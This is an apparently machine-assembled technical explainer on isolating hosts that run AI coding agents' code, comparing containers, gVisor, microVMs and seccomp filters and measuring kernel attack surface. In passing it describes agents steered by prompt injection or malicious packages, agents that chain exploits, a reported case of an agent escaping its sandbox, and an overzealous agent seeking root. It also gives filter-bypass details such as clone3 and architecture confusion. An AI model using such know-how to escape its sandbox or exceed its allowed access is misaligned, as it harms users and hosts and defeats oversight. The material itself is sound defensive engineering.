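# Minimal guest kernels and attack surface reduction for hosts that run AI agents' code

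## What stands between an agent's code and the host

An AI coding agent is a language model joined to a program, usually called a harness, that runs the commands the model writes. The commands run on a host machine, which may be a developer's laptop or a server in a data centre. The host's kernel is the software that controls memory, files, devices and networking for all the other software on the machine. A program that triggers a kernel bug can gain control of the whole machine, so people who build hosts for agents try to limit how much kernel code the agent's commands can reach. One way is to run the commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own small kernel (a minimal guest kernel). Other designs filter the agent's requests to the kernel, or have an ordinary program handle them instead.

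Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent installs a library from a public registry. The installation runs a script that neither the developer nor the agent has read. The script might open a configuration file that the library needs, or the developer's SSH key, which can be used to log in to other machines.

To open a file, a program has to make a system call, a request to the kernel. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* defines the system call as the "fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Linux has several hundred system calls, and the one for opening a file is usually `openat`. The processor separates programs from the kernel with privilege levels. Ordinary programs run in what is usually called ring 3 and the kernel runs in ring 0, as the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj (2026) explains in *From fork() to Fleet*, a talk on sandboxes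 for agents. Code in ring 3 cannot directly access the disk or another program's memory. A system call moves execution into ring 0, at an entry point in the kernel's code.

### One file, opened in four designs

The simplest harness runs the script as an ordinary process on the host. To open a file, the script calls a library function, which places the file's path where the kernel expects it and switches the processor to ring 0, a step that the Linux man-pages' *intro(2)* describes as trapping to kernel mode. The host kernel then follows the path through the directory tree, checks the file's permissions against the user the process runs as, and returns a file descriptor, a number the script can use to read the file. A bug in any of this kernel code could give the script control in ring 0 and access to the memory of every process on the machine. The script may not need a bug, though, because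 it runs as the developer, who has permission to read the SSH key.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system. Linux builds one out of namespaces and cgroups. A namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own copy of it (Linux man-pages, *namespaces(7)*). Linux has eight types, including ones for process IDs, mount points, network devices and user IDs. Cgroups (control groups) limit and measure the resources a group of processes uses, such as processor time and memory (Linux man-pages, *CGROUPS(7)*). The mount namespace matters most for the install script. The path the script tries to read now leads into the container's own directory tree, and if nobody has mounted the developer's home directory there, it finds no key.

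That stops the theft that needed no bug. But the host kernel's code still follows the path, and a bug in that code exposes just as much as before. The developers of gVisor, a rival design, have a product to promote, and they describe a program on a shared kernel as "only one system call away from host compromise". That is a fair description of the structure, though it doesn't show how often usable bugs turn up. Seccomp filters, small programs that determine which system calls the kernel refuses, reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach, but they don't put a second kernel between the program and the host.

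A userspace kernel is an ordinary host program that intercepts system calls from an agent's code and answers them in place of the host kernel. gVisor is the leading example. The userspace kernel can handle some calls without the host kernel. When a process requests its own process ID, for example, the userspace kernel looks it up in its own table. Opening a file stored on the host still requires the host kernel. In the stricter arrangement described in gVisor's *Security Model*, the userspace kernel may not open host files, so a separate helper process opens the file and passes back a descriptor. The host kernel still runs its code for opening files, but the request comes from the helper instead of the agent's code. A setting relaxes this restriction and lets the userspace kernel open host files itself.

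An attacker who exploits a bug in the userspace kernel gets control of a ring 3 process that can make only a short list of host system calls. To take over the host, the attacker also needs a bug in the host kernel that those calls can trigger. Bhardwaj therefore describes the remaining risk as an exploit chain.

A microVM is a virtual machine with very few virtual devices, and it adds three pieces of software:

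- KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, uses processor features that let a second kernel run in ring 0 without ring 0's power over the host.
- The virtual machine monitor (VMM) is a host program that supplies the virtual devices. It opens the special file `/dev/kvm` and through it creates the virtual machine and its virtual processors, a sequence set out in the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) API Documentation*.
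- The guest kernel runs inside the virtual machine and serves the programs there.

The script's system call now goes to the guest kernel, which follows the path, checks permissions and finds the file on what it treats as a disk. If the blocks it needs are already in the guest's memory, no disk request goes to the host. Otherwise the guest kernel requests them from a virtual disk, which is a virtio device. According to *Virtio on Linux*, in the Linux kernel documentation, the guest's driver for such a device sets aside buffers and lists them in a queue in memory that guest and host share, and device code on the host reads from the buffers or writes to them. The VMM picks up the request and reads the blocks from a disk image, which is a large file on the host. The host therefore receives a request for numbered blocks instead of a request to open a file by name, and its kernel never has to follow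 the script's path. Sharing a host directory with the guest lets a developer easily watch the agent's edits, but it removes part of this separation because many file operations then go back to code on the host.

Exploiting a bug in the guest kernel gives an attacker control of the microVM but, by itself, nothing beyond it. The VMM's device code interprets queues that the guest filled, and exploiting a bug there gives the attacker control of a host process, with that process's permissions. Exploiting a bug in KVM can give the attacker control of the host kernel.

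*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, a comparison of gVisor with the Firecracker VMM, places such designs on a spectrum according to how much they move out of the host kernel and into an isolated guest environment. Sources disagree about how well microVMs separate the guest from the host kernel. In *SideKernel*, a paper on a microVM sandbox for macOS, Prasakis (2026) argues from architecture that the agent deals with a stripped-down guest kernel and cannot reach the host's. That is slightly too strong for a Linux host, because KVM is host kernel code, the guest's actions make it run, and a disk read still ends in a read call on the host. gVisor's developers add that emulating a device inside the host kernel can be more complex than serving a simple system call, and that nobody should assume virtualization hardware alone makes a system more or less secure. They also call virtual machines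 the gold standard of workload isolation, however, so the disagreement is narrower than it seems. Both gVisor and microVMs prevent the script from issuing host system calls itself, which most kernel exploits depend on.

### What the agent can reach, and what has to be correct

The attack surface is the code in a trusted component that untrusted code can cause to run, and so might exploit. The trusted computing base is all the code that must be correct for the system to be secure. Unikraft, a company that builds small virtual machines, says in its blog post *the mighty microvm* that a component belongs to this base if a bug in it can compromise everything.

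Some code belongs to the trusted computing base even though the agent cannot call it. A graphics driver that no sandbox can use still runs in ring 0 with the rest of the kernel. The container runtime, which launches sandboxes, takes no requests from the install script. But gVisor's developers list it among the places where their protection fails, because an attacker who exploits it might get it to start a container without gVisor. The script can call nearly all of a microVM's guest kernel, and programs inside the guest rely on that kernel to keep them apart. The host does not rely on it, so the guest kernel is neither attack surface nor part of the trusted computing base where the host's security is concerned.

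A seccomp filter shrinks the attack surface but not the trusted computing base. A microVM, if anything, enlarges the host's trusted computing base, because it adds the VMM and the host kernel is still included. But the agent's code can trigger much less of the host kernel. The attack surface helps predict where an attacker will probe, and the trusted computing base is the list of things to keep patched.

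### Root inside the sandbox

Root is the user with ID 0, for whom the kernel traditionally skips its permission checks. Root's programs still run in ring 3. Bhardwaj distinguishes becoming root, which gives access to secrets such as SSH keys, from exploiting the kernel, which gives access to ring 0 and the memory of other processes. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into capabilities, which an administrator can grant or withhold one at a time. The Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists them. One permits loading kernel modules, which are pieces of code that can be added to a running kernel. Another, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, covers so many operations that *capabilities(7)* suggests it could be called "the new root".

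User namespaces further limit what root can do. A process can have user ID 0 inside the namespace and an ordinary, unprivileged ID outside it. According to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, such a process cannot set the system clock, load a kernel module or create a device, because those operations affect the whole machine and need privilege in the initial namespace. An escape means that code in the sandbox crosses the isolation boundary and gains access to the host or to another sandbox, so an agent that becomes root in such a container and installs system packages there has not escaped.

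| Where the agent is root | What it controls | What must still fail for an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Plain process | The host's files, settings and programs | Nothing, since there is no sandbox |
| Container without a user namespace | The container, under the same user ID as the host's root, minus any capabilities withheld | The remaining restrictions, the container runtime or the host kernel |
| Container with a user namespace | Resources that belong to the container's namespaces | The container runtime or the host kernel |
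| Userspace kernel | Resources that the userspace kernel simulates | The userspace kernel, then the host kernel |
| MicroVM | The guest kernel, including its modules | KVM, or the VMM and whatever confines it |

Root inside a sandbox can still make an escape easier. A process with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in its own namespaces can mount several types of filesystem, which lets it reach kernel code that an ordinary user's process could not. Since Linux 3.8, an unprivileged process has been able to create a user namespace and start in it with a full set of capabilities, so the install script can gain these capabilities without an exploit unless the host's settings forbid it. The newly reachable code belongs to the host kernel in a container and to the guest kernel in a microVM.

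### Three agents to plan for

Prasakis treats the agent as fully privileged inside the sandbox, regardless of why it turned hostile. That assumption is right for testing whether a boundary holds, but it is less useful for deciding how strong the boundary should be, because an agent that writes exploits calls for a stronger boundary than a clumsy one.

**An agent that makes mistakes** can damage the host without intending to, for example by deleting the wrong directory or starting processes in a loop until nothing else can run. Bhardwaj also includes the overzealous agent that tries to get root because its task seems to require it. These mistakes seldom amount to a working kernel exploit. On a host with one user, a container with resource limits and no access to the user's personal files is probably enough to contain most of them. The limits matter more on a host with many tenants (customers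 whose workloads share the hardware), because a runaway loop can stop other tenants' work, and root on the host would give access to every tenant's files.

**An agent steered by malicious text or packages** acts on behalf of an attacker. The text may be in a web page that the agent reads and obeys, an attack known as prompt injection. The model may also invent a plausible package name under which an attacker has already published malware. A package's install script can carry an exploit for a published kernel bug that some hosts have not patched, so the kernel's age and how much of it the script can reach both matter.

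On a single-user machine, an attacker stands to gain that user's credentials and files. Many users leave these exposed. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited the respondents from personal contacts, a startup community and a university course, and treats the result as anecdotal. *Sandboxing and Workload Isolation*, a post by a former security consultant at the hosting company Fly.io, similarly reports that the most common isolation mechanism at technology companies was "nothing". The post partly defends this, because a service that runs alone on its machine has little to be isolated from. That defence no longer holds once a company hosts other people's code or, by the same reasoning, on a laptop whose agent installs packages from strangers.

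On a host with many tenants, an attacker can open an account instead of tricking someone's agent. Providers accept this exposure because the economics of serverless computing (renting out short runs of code) require several customers' workloads to run on the same hardware, as Agache, Brooker and colleagues explain in *Firecracker* (2020). *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM*, by Berk Sunar and co-authors, distinguishes two threats. In the user-to-host model, a malicious customer attacks the VMM, KVM or another host component. In the user-to-user model, the customer tries to read or influence a neighbour's sandbox through the processor they share. This second kind of attack can leak data even if neither kernel has a bug, and gVisor's developers say their sandbox does not prevent such side channels.

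Patching published bugs promptly helps less against an agent that can find vulnerabilities itself, because it can search for an unreported flaw, test it, and look for another to chain to it. Prasakis cites a real case in which an OpenAI agent exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and local network, and inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Against this kind of agent, the number of separate bugs needed to escape becomes important. gVisor's developers point out that their userspace kernel and the host kernel share no code, so an attacker must exploit both. This is a strong defense against an attacker who has one exploit, but a weaker one against an agent that can keep finding more, and the developers' argument doesn't measure how much weaker.

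On a one-user host, an agent that escapes its sandbox can reach the user's accounts and use the machine to attack others. Giving the agent a separate computer with no personal data limits the exposure of those accounts but does little to prevent attacks on other machines. On a host with many tenants, an escape can expose every customer on the server, and if the sandboxes are containers, one bug in the host kernel may be enough to allow it. Bhardwaj advises startup founders to begin with microVMs and consider alternatives only if microVMs don't meet their requirements, reasoning that engineers can often fix slow performance later, while a breach can damage trust permanently.

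## Finding out how much kernel an agent needs

Each of these designs requires a list of the kernel features that the agent's commands use. The list shows which features a container host can block, or which ones a microVM's guest kernel must include. The usual way to make it is to run the agent on typical work and record its system calls. This record tends to understate what the agent will need later. It also doesn't measure the attack surface, because hostile code can make any call the kernel accepts, whether or not the agent has ever needed it.

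### How much of Linux ordinary software uses

For *A Study of Modern Linux API Usage and Compatibility* (2016), Tsai, Jain and colleagues searched the compiled programs and libraries in all 30,976 packages of Ubuntu 15.04 for system calls, without running the code. They weighted the packages by popularity, using reports from about 2.9 million Ubuntu and Debian installations.

Linux 3.19, the version studied, defined 320 system calls. For 224 of these, every installation included at least one program that used the call. A system with only the 40 most important calls could run little more than a program that prints a greeting. With 145 calls it could run about half the software on a typical installation, with 202 about 90%, and with 272 all of it. The processor emulator QEMU needed 270 by itself.

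An agent that may install any Ubuntu package could therefore end up needing 85% of the calls. That estimate could be too high, because programs may contain calls they never make, or too low, because the analysis could not identify the call at 4% of the relevant places in the code and ignored libraries that programs load while running.

A list of system call names doesn't fully show which kernel services a program uses. Some calls cover many operations. `ioctl`, for example, passes a numeric code to a device driver, and Linux 3.19 defined 635 such codes. Tsai and colleagues found 52 in use on every installation and only 280 in use at all. Programs also get kernel services by opening special files under `/proc`, `/sys` and `/dev`.

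### Recording a workload

A usable procedure has five steps:

1. Choose tasks that resemble the agent's real work, including ones that go wrong, such as a failed installation or a test that hangs.
2. Run them on a full kernel that refuses nothing, and record every call with its arguments. The tool `strace` does this, and its `-f` option follows child processes.
3. Extract the other features from the arguments: the type of each socket and mounted filesystem, the special files opened, and the `ioctl` codes. Compare the list of loaded modules before and after, because Linux can load a module automatically when a program creates an unusual socket or mounts a filesystem.
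4. Rerun the tasks with one call refused at a time, to find out which calls have a fallback.
5. Repeat all this when the agent, its base image, its language runtimes or the kernel changes.

`strace` can conflict with a debugger that an agent runs, because both use the kernel's `ptrace` feature and a process can have only one tracer at a time. A monitor built on eBPF, which runs small checked programs inside the kernel, avoids this conflict.

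To decide what a guest kernel must include, the builder has to trace system calls inside the guest, because a tracer on the host can't see the calls that the guest kernel handles. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) ran a short Python script with the data libraries pandas and NumPy in five sandbox products and traced the host process beneath each. It recorded 62 distinct calls under runc (an ordinary container runtime), 41 under gVisor and 13 under Firecracker. Firecracker's count was also 13 for a script that only printed a word, although the pandas and NumPy script needed far more than 13 calls.

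The best-developed method for the fourth step comes from *Loupe* (Lefeuvre, Gain and colleagues, 2023), though its purpose was to show developers of new operating systems which Linux calls to implement first. The tool traces an application, then reruns it twice for each call it recorded. In one run the call returns a "not implemented" error (stubbing), and in the other it returns success without doing anything (faking). If the application still passes its test script in either run, the tool counts the call as not required. A final run checks that these decisions work together. Across 116 applications, the tool traced 180 distinct calls and found that 148 were required.

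Fallbacks are common because programmers expect calls to fail. The standard C library uses `mmap` to get memory if `brk` doesn't work. The database Redis defaults to a terminal width of 80 characters if it can't find out the real width. Agents' tools have fallbacks too. The command `ls`, for example, prints numeric user IDs when it can't open the file of user names. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) presents a system that checks a coding agent's system calls and denies the ones it classifies as unsafe. In runs without an attack, the system wrongly denied at least one system call in 3.42% of the agent's tool calls, but only 7.45% of those tool calls failed as a result.

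A program can pass its test even when some of its features are broken, though. Redis completes its benchmark without `pipe2`, but it can no longer save data to disk. Faking a call's success is also a poor idea on a host built for security, since a program might continue as if it had given up a privilege that it still held. A host that returns errors and never fakes success will probably need to support somewhat more than the 148 calls.

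The method also takes many runs. Redis's test suite uses 68 calls, which require 138 runs, or 414 with the tool's default of three repetitions. The median coding-agent task took roughly eight minutes in one set of measurements, so analyzing a single task of that length with 414 runs would take more than two days. Replaying the commands from one recorded session would be faster than calling the model each time and would keep the commands the same in every run.

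### Why the record stays incomplete

A trace covers only the code paths that the program took while it was being traced. Kang, Marin and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, ran 15 popular container images with varied Docker options and workloads, and found 16.5% more system calls on average than without the variation. Redis made extra calls to flush data to disk once clients began writing, and others when clients wrote in bulk. Docker's `--init` option, which adds a small process to clean up after the others, introduced two more calls, and a container whose filter didn't allow them failed at startup.

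Static analysis, which examines code without running it, produces many false positives, while tracing can't recover the full list of system calls, as Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*. Agents write a lot of Python and shell script, so static analysis suits them badly. It still handles interpreted languages and dynamically loaded libraries poorly, according to the survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026).

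Unlike a fixed application such as Redis, a coding agent may run different programs each time. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 144 runs of coding tasks with two models. An agent given the same task three times produced three entirely different solutions, with different strategies and numbers of files. Running tests took 73% of the time spent on shell commands with one model and 45% with the other, and installing packages took about 10%. They recorded processor and memory use but not system calls, so their results don't show how much the list of calls varied.

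Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that the builder has to fix a static policy before the agent decides what to run. An `npm install` command needs network access and write access to the package directory, but the tests that follow may need neither. A policy that covers both steps can therefore give the tests permissions they don't need.

When Joos and Pradel left only a fixed set of 60 rules in place and denied everything else, the agent's success rate fell from 72.94% to 8.24%, mainly because the rules did not permit writing to the repository. That is a restriction on files, so the result provides little evidence about how well a fixed list of permitted call types would work. The same rules covered 96.69% of the roughly 28,000 decisions in an average task, which suggests that most of an agent's requests are repetitive and that the rest cause the difficulty.

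Tracing can't produce a complete list of the kernel features needed by an agent that installs arbitrary packages. Kang and colleagues exclude general-purpose images such as Ubuntu and Python from their method because they consider it infeasible to reduce the attack surface of these images until someone builds a specific service on them. A coding agent's sandbox is usually such an image, so the builder has to start from what the whole distribution might use and then decide which software the agent can do without.

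### From a calculator to a container host

**A Python calculator** comes closest to having a fixed list of system calls. The interpreter has to load its libraries, allocate memory, read the clock and write an answer. It needs no network, child processes or permission to write files. NumPy may add calls that create and synchronise threads. In the runc traces by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, printing a word took 57 distinct calls and the pandas and NumPy script took 62, so most of the calls came from starting up. Some of the 57 probably belong to the container's own startup. If the tool accepts any Python that the model writes, that code can attempt any system call, so the short list limits it only if the host refuses every other call.

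**A coding agent that installs packages and runs tests** needs a general-purpose Linux system. It starts compilers, shells and test runners, so it uses process creation, pipes, signals and pseudo-terminals. Package managers lock files, create links, change file ownership and sometimes switch user IDs. Downloads need internet sockets and name lookup, and test suites often start local servers or databases, which use Unix sockets and shared memory. Tools that rerun tests after each edit use the kernel's file-watching interface. Few of these programs need to load modules, mount filesystems or open hardware devices.

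**An agent with special tools** needs more, and the cost depends on which kernel has to supply the features:

- *A container daemon* needs namespaces, cgroups, permission to mount filesystems, a layered filesystem such as overlayfs, virtual network cards and bridges, and packet filtering. Running one inside a container usually means giving that container broad privileges or access to the host's own daemon. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) rejects both because they weaken isolation. Docker's product gives each agent a microVM with root access and a complete Docker Engine, so the guest kernel supplies these features.
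- *A debugger* needs `ptrace`, which lets one process read and change another's memory and registers. Performance profilers add the kernel's event-monitoring interface and often the processor's hardware counters.
- *A browser* needs many processes, plenty of shared memory, and fonts and graphics libraries that mostly run in ring 3. Chromium-based browsers also build their own sandbox out of user namespaces and seccomp. A builder who forbids user namespaces to protect the kernel may find that the browser runs only with its own sandbox switched off.
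- *Nested virtual machines* need `/dev/kvm` inside the sandbox. The host's KVM must then imitate the processor's virtualization features for the guest, which brings more host kernel code within reach. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that one microVM product, Arrakis, gave guest programs a working `/dev/kvm` by default.
- *A GPU* needs the vendor's driver, its device files and a large set of `ioctl` codes. In a container, the agent's code calls the host's driver directly. Assigning a whole GPU to a virtual machine moves that driver into the guest, but the host then needs kernel code for device assignment (VFIO) and hardware that limits which memory the GPU can access.

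Containers, debuggers and browsers can add a lot to the guest kernel but little to the host's attack surface. But nested virtualization and GPUs widen the host's attack surface even in a microVM, so it makes sense to give them only to agents that need them, perhaps on separate machines.

### Three measures that can disagree

**The number of system calls** is the easiest measure to obtain, but it may refer to the calls a workload made or to the calls a filter permits. In the product comparison, E2B's filter permitted its Firecracker VMM 55 host calls, and gVisor's filter permitted 84. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested which of 14 kernel features with a history of serious vulnerabilities could be reached from inside each sandbox. Code could reach 7 in E2B and 5 in gVisor, even though gVisor's filter permitted more host calls. Arrakis made the fewest distinct host calls in the Python test,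 8, but had the most reachable features, 12.

Much of this disagreement comes from measuring at different boundaries. Most features that code inside a microVM can reach belong to the guest kernel, so counting them alongside features of a shared host kernel makes microVMs look worse than they are. `/dev/kvm` is an exception because using it involves the host's KVM.

**The number of reachable lines of kernel code** reflects how much code each call can run. Researchers estimate it by compiling a kernel that records which lines run and sending it large numbers of random calls. The result is a lower bound, because random calls don't reach every path.

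**The number of past vulnerabilities in reachable code** is closest to what a builder cares about. To count them, a researcher takes known bugs, finds the lines that each fix changed, and checks whether a sandboxed program can run those lines. A related measure, the Container System call Exposure Measure, combines an analysis of exploit code with a check on which system calls are reachable. *From Hypervisor to Container* reports that security-focused container runtimes are 4.2 to 7.5 times as secure as default ones by this measure. Both measures depend on somebody having looked for bugs. libkrun, the VMM in one of the five products, has no published vulnerabilities, but it has no public fuzzing programme either, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat its record as unmeasured.

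Li, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues (2017), in *Lock-in-Pop*, used the second and third measures to test whether commonly used kernel code is safer. Two students used applications from the 50 most popular Debian packages for 20 hours, and used the test machine as their desktop computer for a week. The team called the lines of kernel code that ran in this time, 12.4% of the kernel, the "popular paths". They then located 40 severe bugs from a public vulnerability database and found one in the popular paths, compared with the five or so expected if bugs were spread evenly.

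The size of the effect is uncertain because only one bug was in the popular paths, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no bugs to about half the rate found elsewhere. The kernel version dates from 2014, and two students' habits are a narrow sample. Still, the proposed explanation that heavy use exposes bugs and developers then fix them is plausible. It may hold less well for bugs triggered only by deliberately strange input, which everyday use seldom supplies. An agent searching for vulnerabilities can also study popular code as easily as obscure code.

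The team then built Lind, a sandbox that confines programs to popular paths, and compared it with other systems on 35 bugs that they could reach from an ordinary program:

| System | Kernel lines reached | Lines outside popular paths | Bugs reached, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXC (containers) | 127,300 | 56,400 | 12 |
| Docker | 119,000 | 49,500 | 8 |
| Graphene (a userspace layer that reimplements Linux calls) | 95,500 | 33,300 | 8 |
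| Lind | 70,300 | 0 | 1 |

Graphene reached a fifth less kernel code than Docker and used only 50 host calls, but both exposed eight bugs. Only four of those bugs were the same. Lind reached more of the popular code than Graphene did but exposed far fewer bugs, partly because it passes on only common options. Graphene, Docker and LXC all let programs open a file with a rarely used option that led to a bug, while Lind allowed the same call only without that option. Reaching a faulty line doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit it, so all four bug counts may be too high.

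The finding gives builders a reason to look at which calls and options remain, as well as how many. Removing 50 obscure calls may improve security more than you would expect from the change in reachable lines. A workload trace can help by separating routine requests from ones that appeared once in a hundred tasks.

### A worked count

Redis is a useful example because several methods have measured it. The last column shows what happens when a sandbox has to run many different programs, which is closer to a coding agent's situation:

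| What is counted | Redis | 116 applications together |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that Linux 3.19 defines (Tsai and colleagues) | 320 | 320 |
| Calls found by static analysis of the compiled program (Lefeuvre and colleagues) | 103 | no figure |
| Calls traced (for Redis, during its test suite) | 68 | 180 |
| Calls required | 42 | 148 |

Redis needs 42 of 320 system calls (13%) to pass its test suite but only 20 (6%) to run its standard benchmark, so the choice of workload alone halves the count. The 116 applications together need 46%. Combining programs also reduces the share of traced calls that can be removed. In Redis, 38% of traced calls have a fallback, compared with 18% across the whole group, because one program may need a call that another can do without.

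An attacker who controls Redis can also attempt the other 278 system calls unless a filter refuses them. Even with a filter, the remaining calls include those for files, memory and networking, which have a great deal of code behind them, so the 13% doesn't measure how much of the kernel the attacker can reach. The percentage would also be lower on a current kernel, because Linux has gained system calls since version 3.19, but Redis would be no safer.

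A list of system calls also doesn't cover everything that software needs from a kernel. Docker's article describes a website build that failed in a microVM on an Apple computer because one component was written for 4-kilobyte memory pages and the sandbox's kernel used 16-kilobyte pages. The author took half an hour to find the cause.

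## Restricting a process on a shared kernel: seccomp and related controls

A container host can turn a list of required kernel features into rules that the host kernel enforces. Seccomp filters block system calls, dropping capabilities removes some of root's privileges, and security modules such as AppArmor and Landlock restrict access to files and sockets. Under all of these controls, the agent's code still runs on the host kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build sandboxes. gVisor and Firecracker, for example, apply seccomp filters to their own host processes.

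### How a filter works

A launcher usually installs the filter just before it starts the untrusted program:

1. The launcher creates a child process, which sets a flag called `no_new_privs`. From then on, the child can't gain privileges by starting a program, even one marked to run as root.
2. The child gives the kernel a short program written for the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), a simple instruction set first used to select network packets. The kernel rejects invalid programs and any with more than 4,096 instructions.
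3. The child calls `execve` to replace itself with the agent's command. The filter stays attached, and every process that the command starts inherits it.
4. At each later system call, the kernel runs the filter first and acts on the value it returns.

A process with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` can install a filter without first setting the `no_new_privs` flag. Other processes must set the flag because a filter can also be used for an attack. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* gives the example of a filter that reports success for `setuid` without running it. A program that starts as root and tries to drop its privileges would then keep running as root.

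The filter receives the system call number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as raw numbers. It has to check the architecture because one processor can accept several calling conventions, and the same number can mean different calls in each. For example, a 64-bit x86 machine usually accepts 32-bit calls too. A filter that checks only call numbers may therefore permit a call that its author meant to refuse.

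The filter can return eight actions, listed here from highest precedence to lowest:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Kill process | The kernel ends the whole process |
| Kill thread | The kernel ends only the calling thread, which can leave the rest of the process in a corrupt state |
| Trap | The call doesn't run, and the thread receives a signal that it can handle |
| Error | The call doesn't run, and the program receives an error number that the filter chose |
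| Notify | A supervisor process decides |
| Trace | A tracer, such as a debugger, decides |
| Log | The call runs and the kernel records it |
| Allow | The call runs |

If a process has several filters, the kernel runs all of them and takes the action with the highest precedence. A new filter can therefore add restrictions but can't cancel an earlier filter's refusal. A sandboxed process can't remove a filter, because hostile code would otherwise start by removing it.

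A seccomp filter can't reliably stop an agent's code from reading the clock, because programs usually do this through code that Linux maps into every process, without a system call. Before Linux 4.8, permitting `ptrace` was dangerous because a tracer could change a system call after the filter had checked it. The kernel documentation still gives this warning without a version limit, but the man-pages and Docker both treat it as a problem of older kernels. On a current kernel, an agent can be allowed to use a debugger without making this bypass possible.

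### Why a filter can't judge a file path

When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel a pointer, the memory address where the path is stored. Seccomp lets the filter see the address but not read the text, because another thread could change the text after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it (Edge, 2020, *Seccomp and deep argument inspection*). This is known as a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

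A filter can therefore refuse every `openat` call, or every one that opens a file for writing, but it can't allow access to the project directory while refusing access to the SSH key. It also can't distinguish a package registry from an attacker's server, because `connect` passes its destination by pointer too.

Newer system calls such as `openat2` are harder still to filter, because they take their options in a structure passed by pointer. `openat2` has options that make following a path safer, but Sarai (2024), in *seccomp filtering for struct pointers*, points out that default container profiles make it harder for programs to use such features. Sarai proposed letting filters inspect these structures, and kernel developers had discussed a similar plan in 2020. According to the current kernel documentation, filters still can't follow pointers.

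Seccomp user notification, available since Linux 5.0, lets an ordinary process decide how to handle a system call. The kernel pauses the call and sends its number and arguments to that process, the supervisor. The supervisor can read the paused program's memory, perform the operation itself, and return a result or an open file descriptor. For instance, a container manager can handle a `mount` request without giving the container permission to mount anything.

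The supervisor can also let the original call continue, but the kernel then reads the program's memory again and the race returns. A safe supervisor copies the argument once, checks the copy, and uses it to carry out the operation. Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v7 0/8] seccomp*, proposes a kernel change that would close the race for calls that continue, but the kernel documentation doesn't describe such a feature yet.

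### A short default-deny profile

Docker and similar runtimes accept a filter as a JSON profile and translate it into BPF instructions. This one is for a small tool that can start threads and processes and connect over IPv4:

```json
{
  "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
  "defaultErrnoRet": 1,
  "architectures": ["SCMP_ARCH_X86_64"],
  "syscalls": [
    {
      "names": ["execve", "openat", "read", "write", "close",
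                "mmap", "munmap", "brk", "futex", "connect",
                "wait4", "exit_group"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW"
    },
    {
      "names": ["socket"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
      "args": [{"index": 0, "value": 2, "op": "SCMP_CMP_EQ"}]
    },
    {
      "names": ["clone"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
      "args": [{"index": 0, "value": 2114060288, "valueTwo": 0,
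                "op": "SCMP_CMP_MASKED_EQ"}]
    },
    {
      "names": ["clone3"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
      "errnoRet": 38
    }
  ]
}
```

`defaultAction` refuses every call that no later rule permits, and `defaultErrnoRet` sets the error number to 1, "operation not permitted". The man-pages strongly recommend this approach over a list of forbidden calls, which would need updating whenever Linux added a dangerous new call.

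`architectures` admits only ordinary 64-bit calls. Programs compiled for 32-bit x86 won't run.

The first rule permits the listed calls with any arguments. The list must use the kernel's names for calls, which can differ from the C library's. For example, the GNU C library's `fork` function makes a `clone` call, and its `open` function has made an `openat` call since version 2.26. The list is too short for real use and lacks calls that Python needs just to start.

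The `socket` rule checks the first argument (index 0), which selects the type of network. It permits the value 2, which means IPv4, and the default rule refuses every other type. Emily (2026), in a post to a security mailing list, gives the opposite kind of rule, which refuses type 38 and suits a profile that otherwise permits sockets. Permitting one value is safer than refusing one, because the kernel may ignore part of an argument that the filter checks in full. A program can then write a refused value in another form that the filter doesn't match.

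`clone` starts a thread or a process and can put a new process in new namespaces. It takes its options as bits in an integer argument, so the filter can check them. The number 2114060288 combines the bits for seven types of namespace, and the rule permits the call only if none of those bits is set. The tool can therefore start ordinary threads and processes but can't use `clone` to create a user namespace.

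`clone3` does the same job as `clone` but takes its options in a structure, where the filter can't read them. Permitting it would let programs get around the `clone` rule, so the last rule refuses it with error 38, "function not implemented", instead of the default error. Berrangé (2021), in *seccomp*, found that a new version of the GNU C library tried `clone3` first and fell back to `clone` only on error 38. Any other error was fatal, so programs in Docker containers couldn't start threads.

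### Docker's default profile and Kubernetes

Docker's default profile has the same structure but permits far more. According to Docker, it blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls and is "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility". The blocked calls include those that load kernel modules, mount filesystems, set the clock, restart the machine or create namespaces.

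More than half of the calls that Docker lists as blocked also require a capability that containers lack by default, so the filter is a second barrier. It may be the only barrier for others, such as the calls that use the kernel's store of keys, which all containers share, and `userfaultfd`, which lets a program handle its own memory faults. The filter also depends on the container's capabilities. Adding `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` to make one tool work also relaxes the filter, including its restrictions on `clone` and `clone3`. A builder should drop every capability and restore only those that the workload needs. An agent that installs system packages as root will probably need the capabilities for changing file ownership and switching users.

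The profile allows nearly all the system calls a coding agent uses, including those for files, memory, processes and ordinary networking, so all the kernel code that handles those calls remains reachable. It doesn't restrict which files a program opens or which servers it contacts.

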